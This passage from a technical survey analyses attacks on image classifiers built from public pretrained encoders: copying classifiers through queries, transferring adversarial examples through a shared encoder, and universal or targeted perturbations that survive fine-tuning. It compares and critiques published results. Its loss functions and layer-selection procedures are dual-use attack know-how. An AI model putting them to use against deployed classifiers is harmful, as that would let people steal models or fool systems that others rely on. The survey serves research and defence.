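The three scores from head B were all negative, so a service that returned only labels would have answered "indoors" each time. The attacker would have learned which side of the boundary each embedding is on, but not its distance from the boundary.

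In Fu and colleagues' experiment, returning only labels cut the fidelity of the copy built on the correct encoder from 62.02% to 28.48% on SVHN and from 76.35% to 54.71% on Food-101. The drop on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 98.16% to 92.80%. On all three services, this copy still matched the target more often with labels alone than the CLIP copy did with full scores. Keeping the encoder secret may therefore protect a classifier more than hiding its scores.

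*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk et al., 2025) reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers. It reports that every paper that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities give better copies, and that explanations of a model's predictions help the attacker even more than probabilities do.

### A better encoder can beat the right one

Fu and colleagues tested one target encoder, ResNet-50, and one wrong encoder, CLIP, which differs from it in architecture, training data and training method. They didn't try a more similar encoder, such as Microsoft's ResNet-50, although it was on their list of candidates. If a copy built on Microsoft's version did nearly as well as one built on the target encoder, using a similar encoder would be almost as useful to an attacker as using the right one.

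Oliynyk and colleagues compared a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-18 as copies of a ResNet-34 target. All three models started from ImageNet weights. With 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copy had slightly higher fidelity, at 82.7% against 81.8%. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 copy had higher fidelity, at 96.8% against 95.4%. However, these attackers had the target's training images, which may have made the choice of encoder less important.

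Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, provide more direct evidence against the value of matching the target's encoder. They trained linear heads on frozen encoders and copied the resulting classifiers using only the labels for 5,000 ImageNet images. One set of copies used the target's own encoder, and the other used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images. The table gives the copies' fidelity for two of the target encoders.

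| Target's encoder | Copy's encoder | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | 71.6% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/16 | 84.6% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | ViT-L/16 | 82.3% | 49.7% | 54.2% |

When the target used ResNet-50, the right encoder gave a worse copy on all three datasets. The gap on Indoor-67 could be chance, because two sets of results for copying a ViT-L/16 target with ViT-L/16 differ by up to two points. Across the four ResNets that Raj and Varma tried, the right encoder did worse in 8 of 12 cases. It did better in all five comparable cases where the target used one of the smaller transformers.

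The lack of scores can't fully explain why Fu and colleagues got a different result, since their copies on the correct encoder also did best with labels only. But Raj and Varma used a tenth as many queries, and their heads may not have been fully trained. Their ResNet-50 classifier reached only 80.2% on CIFAR-10, while Fu and colleagues' reached 91.9%. With few queries, an attacker may do better with the strongest public encoder than with the target's own, at least when the target's is older and weaker.

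### Targets whose encoder has changed

Many developers adapt an encoder with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some layers. A layer with weight matrix W then uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 layer, W has 589,824 weights, while B and A together have 6,144 at rank 4, the setting in the experiment below. The adapted encoder's embeddings differ from the public encoder's, but an attacker who has W only has B and A left to learn for that layer.

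Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, copied five classifiers that use LoRA on a ViT-Base encoder. Their attacker knows only the names of the classes. A language model turns the names into descriptions, an image generator draws them, and the attacker sends 10,000 of the pictures to the service. In one version of the attack, the attacker saves queries for pictures on which the copy is unsure or disagrees with the intended class. That version gave these accuracies:

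| Classifier | Target | Copy on the same encoder | Copy on a different encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 (birds) | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor-67 | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food-101 | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers102 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

Using the same encoder as the target added 18 to 36 percentage points. The abstract reports success of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", where success is the copy's accuracy as a share of the target's. But the 96.60% came from a copy that used the same encoder, and the best result with a different encoder was 76.09%.

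Some of the gap may be due to the encoders' quality. Wang and colleagues tried only one wrong encoder, a ViT-Base trained to fill in missing parts of images from ImageNet-1k, a much smaller collection than the target's encoder was trained on. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the wrong encoder was stronger than the right one. Neither experiment isolated the effect of the match by using a wrong encoder about as good as the right one.

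Label-only answers had mixed effects here. When the attacker queried the classifier with all the pictures rather than a selection, the copy's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00% with the same encoder. With the different encoder, accuracy on Caltech-256 rose from 51.75% to 56.69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels kept the Caltech-256 copy from fitting the synthetic pictures too closely.

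Fine-tuning the encoder doesn't prevent copying either. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 for each of five tasks. They then trained copies from the same pretrained weights, using the probabilities each target returned for 100,000 ImageNet images. The copies reached 75% to 97% of their targets' accuracy, but did worse when the attacker used another architecture or received only labels.

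On Caltech-256, Raj and Varma's ViT-L/16 copies even agreed more often with a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 (60.2%) than with a frozen one (44.8%). The fine-tuned target was more accurate (86.0% against 58.5%), which fits Oliynyk and colleagues' finding that accurate targets are easier to copy faithfully.

Full fine-tuning stops an attacker from solving directly for the head, because the attacker no longer knows the exact embeddings. Zanella-Beguelin and colleagues instead trained a copy of the encoder and then solved for the last layer algebraically. This worked better than earlier attacks that relied on training alone, and it needed no extra queries.

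### Services that publish their encoder

Some services tell users which encoder they use. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which users run a public encoder on their own computers and send encrypted embeddings to a private head, so the company never sees the images. To make the head harder to copy, the encoder takes features from many of the network's layers and compresses them with a fixed random projection into 104,000 numbers.

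Wei and colleagues first copied an ordinary classifier that used a ResNet50v2 encoder and had 94.54% accuracy on Caltech101. Their attacker started from the same public weights and trained the whole network on the target's probabilities for 6,400 ImageNet images. The copy reached 93.11% accuracy. The same attack on a *Gecko* service produced a copy with 85.71% accuracy. Freezing the public network reduced this to 83.38%. When the attacker also kept the service's exact projection, leaving only a one-layer head to learn, accuracy fell to 55.81%.

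The attacker did worst when it had the target's exact encoder and the least left to learn. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the other copies being able to adjust more of the network. The number of queries probably matters too, since solving for a linear head with 104,000 inputs would take 104,001 suitable images, and the attacker had 6,400.

The size of the embedding is only part of the explanation. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues compared *Gecko* with a service whose head used only the network's final features, keeping the embeddings about the same size. Copies of the final-feature service were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of *Gecko*, with budgets from 200 to 5,000 queries. All the classifiers that Fu and colleagues copied also have heads that use only the final features.

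## Transferring attacks between classifiers that share an encoder

An attacker who has copied a classifier can use the copy to compute images that mislead the original. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could compute such images from the public encoder alone. Their target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with a frozen ImageNet encoder and one new layer. The attacker knew the encoder but not the new layer, the training data or the number of classes.

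Public ImageNet encoders usually come with their original head, which recognises ImageNet classes. The attacker runs the photograph through this head, picks a class ranked below the top one, and uses projected gradient descent to push the photograph towards that class. The photograph doesn't have to belong to any ImageNet class. The attack changes the photograph's embedding, and the target's head receives the same changed embedding. The attack worked better with classes that the original head already ranked as likely than with unlikely ones.

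With ε = 8/255 and 80 steps, the attack raised the target's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the encoder. The paper describes the target as a ResNet-50 but then describes the attack as using "the same" ResNet-18. If the two encoders differed, the experiment measured transfer between encoders.

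Abdelkader and colleagues also found that having a head made almost no difference to the attack when the surrogate and the target were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They compared an attack that used the surrogate's head with one that used only the average embedding of each class, pushing each image away from the average of its own class and towards the others. At ε = 8/255, the target's accuracy fell to 11.01% with the head and 10.57% without it. At ε = 4/255, it fell to 35.24% with the head and 37.64% without it.

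### Sixteen classifiers for each encoder

Arakelyan and colleagues studied the same situation on a much larger scale, with 21 encoders and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Flowers-102 and Oxford-IIIT Pets. The classifiers built on one encoder differ in three ways:

- Training mode: the developer trains either the head alone or all the weights.
- Dataset: any of the four.
- Head depth: one layer or three.

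This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 classifiers per encoder, or 336 in total. The paper reports 352, and the researchers may have trained the other 16 for a separate test on one encoder.

The study used each classifier in turn as the target, with the others on the same encoder as surrogates. If the target is a flower classifier with a three-layer head and fully fine-tuned weights, a surrogate that differs only in having a one-layer head represents an attacker who knows everything except the head's depth. A pet classifier with a frozen encoder and a one-layer head represents an attacker who knows only the encoder. Each encoder has 16 classifiers, which form 240 ordered pairs, so there are 5,040 pairs across the 21 encoders. The study's total of about 20,000 comparisons is larger because it also counts different types of attack.

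For each pair, Arakelyan and colleagues compared the surrogate's attack with a white-box attack on the target. The drop in success measures how much the attacker's incomplete knowledge of the target weakens the attack.

The 21 encoders are mostly older ones and do not include CLIP or DINOv2. All of them learned from unlabelled images, 11 by restoring colour to grey photographs or by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs.

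### Which training details help the attacker

Getting the training mode wrong weakened the attack most, followed by getting the dataset wrong and then the depth of the head. Arakelyan (2024), in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, a thesis that reprints the study, adds that the results were consistent across the other attack types.

Surrogate attacks came close to white-box success when the developer had trained only the head, but were much weaker when the developer had trained all the weights. In the latter case, it hardly mattered which details the attacker knew. An attacker who finds out that the developer trained all the weights still has only the public weights, so the ranking shouldn't be read as a list of secrets for developers to keep.

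A second analysis also suggests that the target matters more than the surrogate. Arakelyan and colleagues measured how uncertain the targets' answers were on attacked images and tested which factors explained the differences. Their F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a value near 1 or below means that a factor explains little. F was 1,239 for the target's training mode and 1,184 for its dataset, compared with 0.5 and 5 for the surrogate's. This supports the point only indirectly, because uncertainty isn't the same as error.

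### What the success rates include

Arakelyan and colleagues report average success rates for each encoder and dataset in an appendix. These rates include the target's ordinary mistakes. The table below groups the averages and adds the error rate of a classifier that guesses at random.

| Encoders | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 trained to restore colour | 88–90% | 98–99% | 25–27% | 50% |
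| The other 16 | 48–63% | 64–85% | 25–50% | 44–50% |
| Random guessing | 90% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the classifiers that use colour-restoring encoders may have been nearly useless even before they were attacked. Attacks seem to work best against these classifiers, but the rates are almost exactly what guessing would produce. The appendix does not list the error rates on clean images that would settle this.

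The Flowers and Pets columns are harder to explain, because the same encoders score far below guessing there. The averages may include targeted attacks, which succeed only when the target gives one particular wrong label. Against a random guesser on Pets, 97% of untargeted attacks and 3% of targeted ones would count as successful, which averages to 50%. That wouldn't explain the 25% on Flowers. The averages are therefore poor evidence about which encoders are safer. The ranking of training details is more reliable, because it compares attacks on the same targets, whose clean errors count equally for each attack.

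### The backbone attack

Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the encoder alone, without a surrogate classifier. This "backbone attack" uses the cosine objective introduced earlier:

L(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

L is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and the image, but does not need a label, the target classifier's head or any queries to it. Here the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, although a single perturbation can also work on many images.

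This objective moves the embedding away from the original without specifying a direction. In the earlier two-number example, the cat on the sofa had the embedding (0.5, 1.5). Both (1.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5) are perpendicular to it, so both give L = 1. Head A, which computes a − b, outputs 2 for (1.5, −0.5), which changes the label to "dog", but −2 for (−1.5, 0.5), which leaves it as "cat". Head B outputs "indoors" for both. If a head has a hundred classes, there are fewer directions in which an embedding can move far without changing the label, so moving away in a random direction is more likely to change it.

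In the experiments, the backbone attack beat almost all the surrogate attacks and was nearly as successful as the white-box attack, though the text includes no figure for the gap. On average it also changed the target's output probabilities more than the white-box attack did.

An attacker does better by ignoring the surrogate's head, because the head steers the attack towards whatever matters for the surrogate's own task. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) show how much this can weaken a transferred attack in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They put two heads on a small frozen DINOv2 encoder, one to classify photographs and one to label every pixel (segmentation). They then compared attacks on the encoder, using nearly the same cosine objective, with attacks that used one of the heads. The typical change to a pixel was about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

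| What the attacker used | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Encoder only (patch embeddings) | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Encoder and classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Encoder and segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% |

Attacking the encoder alone damaged each task almost as much as the attack built for that task. An attack through the segmentation head left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy, so an attacker facing a frozen encoder can do much better with no head than with the wrong one. The choice of embedding also matters, since an attack on the encoder's single summary vector left the classifier with 7.9% accuracy.

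### Encoder weights against training details

Arakelyan and colleagues then asked whether an attacker would do better with the encoder's weights alone or with every training detail but no weights. They trained two sets of classifiers, one as targets and the other as surrogates, from a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained with SwAV, a method that groups similar images without labels. The two sets had the same modes, datasets and depths, but different batch sizes.

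On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as the attacks from matching surrogates. The two performed nearly equally on Flowers and Pets. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the encoder's weights is equivalent to knowing all the training details.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an attacker who already has the encoder gains little by also training a matching classifier, and so can skip that step. As the paper describes it, the surrogate and target classifiers all started from the same SwAV encoder, so the attacker in the "no weights" case lacked only the target's final weights. Where the developer trained only the head, the surrogate and target had identical encoders.

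Testing the stated question would need surrogates that match the target's dataset, training mode and depth but use a different encoder.

### How far full fine-tuning protects a classifier

According to Arakelyan and colleagues, the backbone attack works well however the developer trained the target. Pulfer and colleagues got a very different result. They adapted three public encoders (DINOv2, MAE and MSN) to ImageNet, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They then attacked the adapted models with images computed on the original weights. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

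| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA barely weakened the attack, while full fine-tuning stopped most of it. An attack that also used a classification head was somewhat more effective against the fully fine-tuned MAE and MSN models, but their accuracy stayed above 75%. Neither attack accounts for fine-tuning, unlike those in *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024).

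One possible reason for the disagreement is the amount of fine-tuning. ImageNet has more than a million training images, while Flowers and Pets have a few thousand at most, so the encoders in Arakelyan and colleagues' study may have changed less from their public weights (a smaller δ in the earlier notation).

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then fine-tuned all its weights on just 74 images from USPS, a similar collection. Attacks computed on the original network cut the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 17.53% on images it had classified correctly before the attack. A network trained from scratch on USPS kept more than 80% accuracy under the same attacks. The perturbation was fairly large, at about 16/255 of the brightness range.

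Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had another classifier fine-tuned from the same pretrained network as the target, but not the pretrained network itself. That network was trained on house numbers, and the two classifiers were then fine-tuned on different digit datasets. The target kept 70.59% accuracy under the attack. This fits the finding that the encoder itself makes a better surrogate than a classifier fine-tuned from it, although the comparison isn't clean because the targets in the two experiments started from different pretrained networks.

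"Fully fine-tuned" is therefore too broad a term for judging risk, because it applies both to a network fine-tuned on 74 new images and to one fine-tuned on a million. Varying the amount of fine-tuning while holding the encoder and the attack fixed would show how much fine-tuning a developer needs, but none of these three studies did this.

### The black-box attacker had ten queries

Arakelyan and colleagues write that the backbone attack transfers far better than a "strong black-box attack with a sizeable query and iteration budget". They allowed the black-box attack ten queries per image. Elsewhere in the paper, they say such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000 queries, so theirs had at most 1% of the usual number.

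The attack they chose comes from *Square Attack* (2019). It first raises or lowers the pixels in vertical stripes by the full perturbation budget. It then tries the same change on randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that lower the target's confidence in the correct class. The original tests on ImageNet classifiers allowed up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Target | Median queries | Average queries | Images never fooled |
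|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 31 | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 73 | 0.0% |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 197 | 0.3% |

After ten queries, the attack had not yet succeeded on about half of the images against ResNet-50 and more than half against Inception v3. With enough queries, it succeeded on practically every image. These results also suggest that 1,000 queries is too high an estimate for a good black-box attack, at least at this perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Arakelyan and colleagues don't state their budget, and a smaller one would require more queries.

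Their result therefore shows that knowing the encoder helps an attacker more than ten queries do. It doesn't show that the backbone attack is stronger than black-box attacks in general. Against a fully fine-tuned target, a black-box attack that used many more queries would probably work better.

Unequal comparisons of this kind are a known problem. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that assume less knowledge. In one case, they gave the older attack surrogate models and overturned the claim that the newer one was better. They also describe hybrid attacks, which compute a starting image on a surrogate and then improve it with queries to the target. An attacker who knows the encoder could do the same with the backbone attack's output, so using the encoder and querying the target are not strict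 alternatives. Arakelyan and colleagues didn't test that combination.

The backbone attack's main advantage is that it sends the target nothing before the final image. This helps when the attacker gets no feedback, or when the service limits queries or watches for suspicious ones. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder has to identify it first, which takes 310 queries with the method of Fu and colleagues. Square Attack averages 73 queries per image on ResNet-50, so it would use about 310 queries on four images. An attacker who wants to alter more than four images would save queries by identifying the encoder, provided the target has kept it frozen.

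### What happens with the wrong encoder

Every surrogate in Arakelyan and colleagues' study was built from the target's own encoder, so the study doesn't measure how much worse an attacker would do after guessing the wrong encoder. A developer who wants to hide the encoder needs that measurement.

Pulfer and colleagues ran that comparison on 18 encoders. They computed attacks on each one and tested them on classifiers and segmentation models built from the others. Attacks seldom transferred, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between a large and a small encoder from the same family, but still unreliable. So for frozen encoders, the advantage seems to come from having the target encoder's weights.

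Shared training data can sometimes take the place of a shared encoder. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Abdelkader and colleagues, the attacker also used a ResNet-18 surrogate against two other architectures trained on the same dataset. An attack with ε = 8/255 that didn't use the surrogate's head reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to 26.35% and SENet-18's to 23.74%. Hiding the architecture and weights would have given those two classifiers little protection, because the attacker had their training data.

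## Perturbations that work on every classifier built from one encoder

The backbone attack needs a separate computation for each image, so the attacker must have the image first. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once from the public encoder and can add to any image. The attacker can prepare it before knowing which products will use the encoder, what they will classify or what photographs they will receive. But the same pattern has to work on very different photographs, and often on an encoder whose weights have since changed.

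### A pattern aimed at the first layer

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed a universal perturbation to keep working after the encoder is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned three public encoders and found that the weights changed more in later layers than in early ones. The first layers mainly detect edges and textures, which photographs of birds and cars share, so fine-tuning changes these layers little.

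The attacker therefore looks for the pattern δ that makes the first layer's output as large as possible on average:

maximize E‖f₁(x + δ)‖², with every value in δ between −0.05 and 0.05

Here f₁(x) is the first layer's output for image x, E is the average over photographs from the pretraining data, and 0.05 is about 13/255. The aim is to add so much to the first layer's responses that the useful signal becomes hard to detect. Suppose two edge detectors respond to part of an image with 1 and 2. If the pattern raises these responses to 6 and 7, the squared length grows from 5 to 85, and the later layers receive two nearly equal responses instead of one that is twice the other.

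A fuller version of the attack also trains the pattern on random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, because a developer's photographs may differ from the pretraining data in both. On a ResNet-50 this raised average success from 71.2% to 77.8%.

Ban and Dong tested the patterns on ten classification tasks and, like Arakelyan and colleagues, counted every wrong label as a success. Average success was 72.2% for a ResNet-101 and 95.3% for a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, a method that learns by filling in missing parts of images. The best earlier attacks reached 59.3% and 77.7%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tested each pattern at four stages of its computation and reported the best result, which an attacker who has never queried the target couldn't identify.

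An attack that works well on the encoder's original task can transfer badly. On the ResNet-101, an ordinary universal perturbation, which pushes images over the nearest ImageNet decision boundary, caused errors on 88.1% of ImageNet images but only 43.9% of images in the ten new tasks. The basic first-layer attack caused errors on 37.4% of ImageNet images and 67.0% of images in the new tasks.

Ban and Dong attribute the difference to how well the gradients from different images agree. The average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for the ordinary one, so a change that helps the first-layer attack on one image usually helps on the next. This explanation has little support as a general rule, because among the seven older attacks they compared, the most successful on new tasks had the lowest similarity, 0.0008.

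They also varied the amount of fine-tuning, unlike the studies of full fine-tuning described earlier. After 5 passes over the training images in STL-10, a model labelled 95.4% of clean test images correctly and 55.0% of attacked ones. By the 19th pass, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 percentage points, but its accuracy under attack had fallen to 29.0%. Longer fine-tuning therefore made this model more vulnerable. But STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so even 19 passes is far less training than one pass over ImageNet.

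### A generator that changes fine texture

Ban and Dong's attack uses the photographs the encoder was pretrained on. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, assumed that the attacker has neither those photographs nor the target's data. Their attack, AdvEncoder, can use an unrelated collection of unlabelled images.

Attacks on a classifier normally use its labels to find a direction that moves an image out of its class. An encoder returns only a vector, and, as with the backbone attack, pushing that vector away from its starting point may not change the label. Zhou and colleagues instead used the embedding of the unaltered image and the image's fine texture, both of which an attacker can compute without a label. They chose texture because earlier research found that image networks rely heavily on it.

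AdvEncoder trains a small network, the generator, to produce a pattern δ that minimizes

L = L_adv − 5·‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖ + ‖δ‖

L_adv falls as the altered image's embedding becomes less similar to the original's and more similar to those of other images. The filter H keeps only high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The last term keeps the pattern faint.

For example, suppose four neighbouring pixels each have a brightness of 100. Adding 10 to each brightens the patch to 110 but adds no texture. Alternately adding and subtracting 10 gives 110, 90, 110, 90, a fine stripe with the same average brightness as the original. Both changes use the same perturbation budget, but only the stripe affects the middle term. If H is linear, as such filters usually are, H(x + δ) − H(x) equals H(δ). The last two terms then add up to about −4‖δ‖ for a pattern made entirely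 of fine texture and +‖δ‖ for a perfectly smooth one, for any photograph. These terms therefore reward texture and penalize smooth changes, and only L_adv depends on the encoder.

The generator always receives the same random numbers as input, so it produces one universal pattern. Zhou and colleagues also trained a patch version, which covers 3% of the image in the bottom right corner and can change those pixels by any amount.

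They trained a linear layer on each frozen encoder and then attacked it. The encoders were all ResNet-18s and came from 14 pretraining methods. Across 224 combinations of encoder, attacker's data and task, average success was 76% for the faint pattern at ε = 10/255 and 91% for the patch.

AdvEncoder's formal goal is to change the label the target classifier assigns, which doesn't always cause an error. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) later tested the attack on one animal classifier. It changed 63.4% of labels and raised the error rate from 15.0% to 64.5%. The share of changed labels is close to the final error rate because the classifier was accurate before the attack.

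Zhou and colleagues compared AdvEncoder with Ban and Dong's first-layer attack on six ImageNet encoders used to classify STL-10. AdvEncoder averaged 56%, and the best version of the first-layer attack averaged 42%. Both attacks used CIFAR-10 images to make their patterns, which suits AdvEncoder's assumptions better. The first-layer attack might have done better with the ImageNet photographs it was designed for.

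Zhou and colleagues also report that AdvEncoder still worked well after full fine-tuning, but they tested this on only one pretraining method and showed the results only in charts. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) described a single pattern that disrupts several encoders for medical slides, including some that the attacker did not use to make it.

### Finding the weakest layers

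Ban and Dong always attacked the first layers. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) instead measures which layers are easiest to disturb, and computes a separate perturbation for each image. The attack is for vision transformers, which pass a vector for each patch, called a token, through a series of layers. At layer k, the attacker tries to reduce the average similarity between the original and altered tokens:

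Sₖ(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σₜ cos(fₖ(x)ₜ, fₖ(x′)ₜ)

T is the number of tokens, 197 in a typical model. The researchers found that a lower S on the public encoder went with higher success on fine-tuned models, whichever layer it came from. This lets the attacker choose layers without querying the target:

1. Attack the first layer alone for three steps. If S₁ falls below 0.25, use the result.
2. Otherwise, attack every layer from a third of the way up to the last, all together, for 20 steps. Note the four layers with the lowest S.
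3. Start again from the original image and attack only those four layers.

The layers where the attack reduced S most depended on how the encoder was pretrained. In 12-layer encoders, they were layers 1 to 3 for MAE and layers 7 to 9 for DINO, which learns from unlabelled images by comparing different views of them. For AugReg, which learns from labelled images, they were layers 11 and 12.

The researchers adapted the three encoders to ten datasets using full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules alongside the frozen layers. They also reran the attack by Ban and Dong. The perturbation budget was 10/255. The table gives error rates averaged over the ten datasets, with the rates on clean images for comparison.

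| Encoder | Images | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Clean | 17.6% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| MAE | First-layer pattern | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| MAE | Weakest-layer attack | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO | Clean | 11.7% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| DINO | First-layer pattern | 23.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| DINO | Weakest-layer attack | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| AugReg | Clean | 13.4% | 15.8% | 18.1% |
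| AugReg | First-layer pattern | 34.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| AugReg | Weakest-layer attack | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Averaged over the encoders, the weakest-layer attack scored 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% after LoRA and 95.3% after AdaptFormer. Random guessing on these ten datasets would be wrong about 96% of the time, so most of the attacked classifiers were almost useless.

On MAE, the universal pattern did as well as the attack that computes a perturbation for each image. On the fully fine-tuned DINO models, it raised the error rate by only 11 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from using one pattern for every image, but the choice of layer matters too. An older attack that also computes a perturbation for each image, but always disturbs layer 8, scored 82.5% on the fully fine-tuned DINO models and 71.4% on the MAE ones.

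Some models were much more resistant than average. After full fine-tuning on the house numbers in SVHN, the DINO model had an error rate of only 37.1% under the weakest-layer attack, compared with 78.0% after LoRA and 90.3% after AdaptFormer. House numbers don't look much like ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning may have changed the encoder more than usual.

Larger models may also be more robust. On four datasets, fully fine-tuned AugReg models had error rates of 93% for the small version, 88% for base and 75% for large. However, the base version averages 95% on the same datasets in the paper's main results, so differences in setup could explain part of this trend.

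The attack also worked on object detection and segmentation models with an MAE encoder, cutting the detector's score from 51.5 to 35.6 and the segmentation model's from 48.1 to 15.5. The first-layer pattern lowered the scores almost as much, to 35.7 and 17.5. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) extended this kind of attack on transformers to captioning, image search and depth estimation in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*.

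### Pulling many images towards one

All three attacks cause errors without controlling which label the target gives. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that control. The attacker picks one "threat image" y and tries to alter every other image so that it has the same embedding as y and the target gives it the same label. PEI also matches embeddings, in order to identify encoders, but its images can look like noise, whereas these altered images must resemble the originals.

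Lei and colleagues trained a generator G that takes a photograph x as input and outputs a perturbation made for it, minimizing

L = 2·‖f(x + G(x)) − f(y)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

Once the attacker has trained G for one encoder and one threat image, a new photograph needs only a single pass through G.

Using a separate perturbation for each image matters more in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. In the earlier two-number example, moving the cat at (0.5, 1.5) to the dog at (3, 1) takes a shift of (2.5, −0.5), while an image at (2, 0) needs a shift of (1, 1) to reach the dog. If the encoder were linear, one fixed pattern would shift both embeddings equally and could not move both to the dog. Real encoders aren't linear, but the same difficulty appeared in the experiments. Over seven encoders, a shared pattern gave the threat image's label to 35% of images on CIFAR-10, 76% on STL-10 and 9% on Animals-10,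 a set of animal photographs. The generator scored more than 99.9% on all three.

The measure of distance also matters. When Lei and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, the success rate became erratic, at 100% for some encoders and 0% for others. Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector. The embedding (1.5, 0.5) points in the same direction as the dog's (3, 1), but head B, which computes 0.6a + 0.8b − 2, gives it −0.7, "indoors", and gives the dog 0.6, "outdoors". Cosine distance is adequate for moving an embedding away from its original position, as in the backbone attack, but matching a chosen embedding also requires the right length.

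The main experiment used ten encoders, each a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. Lei and colleagues tested every pairing of three image sets for training the generator with three target tasks. Success averaged 92% over the nine pairings and was lowest, at 61%, when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images and the target classified Animals-10. On CLIP, a much larger encoder, success averaged 96% and was never below 67%. Between 6% and 10% of the test images already belonged to the chosen class, so they would count as successes without an attack.

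Four generators also worked on encoders they weren't trained for, averaging about 73%, though individual results ranged from 4% to nearly 100%. These encoders all had the same architecture and pretraining data, so an attacker shouldn't expect as much transfer between two unrelated public encoders.

Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned six of the encoders together with their heads on STL-10, and the attack's success rate averaged 97%. This is weak evidence that the attack survives full fine-tuning. The test left out the four encoders that had best resisted the attack on STL-10 when frozen. STL-10 also shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning probably changed the encoders little. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained the generator on the original encoder or on the fine-tuned one, which an outside attacker wouldn't have.

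### Comparing results before and after fine-tuning

The four attacks' headline figures look similar, but they come from different tests:

| Attack | Largest pixel change | What counts as success | Frozen | Partly tuned | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer pattern | 13/255 | Any wrong label | – | – | 72–95% |
| AdvEncoder pattern | 10/255 | A changed label | 76% | – | Chart only |
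| Weakest-layer attack | 10/255 | Any wrong label | – | 95% | 93% |
| Targeted attack | Not stated | The threat image's label | 92% | – | 97%, with the doubts above |

These differences are too large to allow a ranking. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 100 images before an attack, and the attack changes 30 of the correct labels and no others. The success rate is 70% if every wrong label counts, and 30% if only changed labels count. If only labels changed to the attacker's chosen target count, the same 100 answers might give a rate close to zero.

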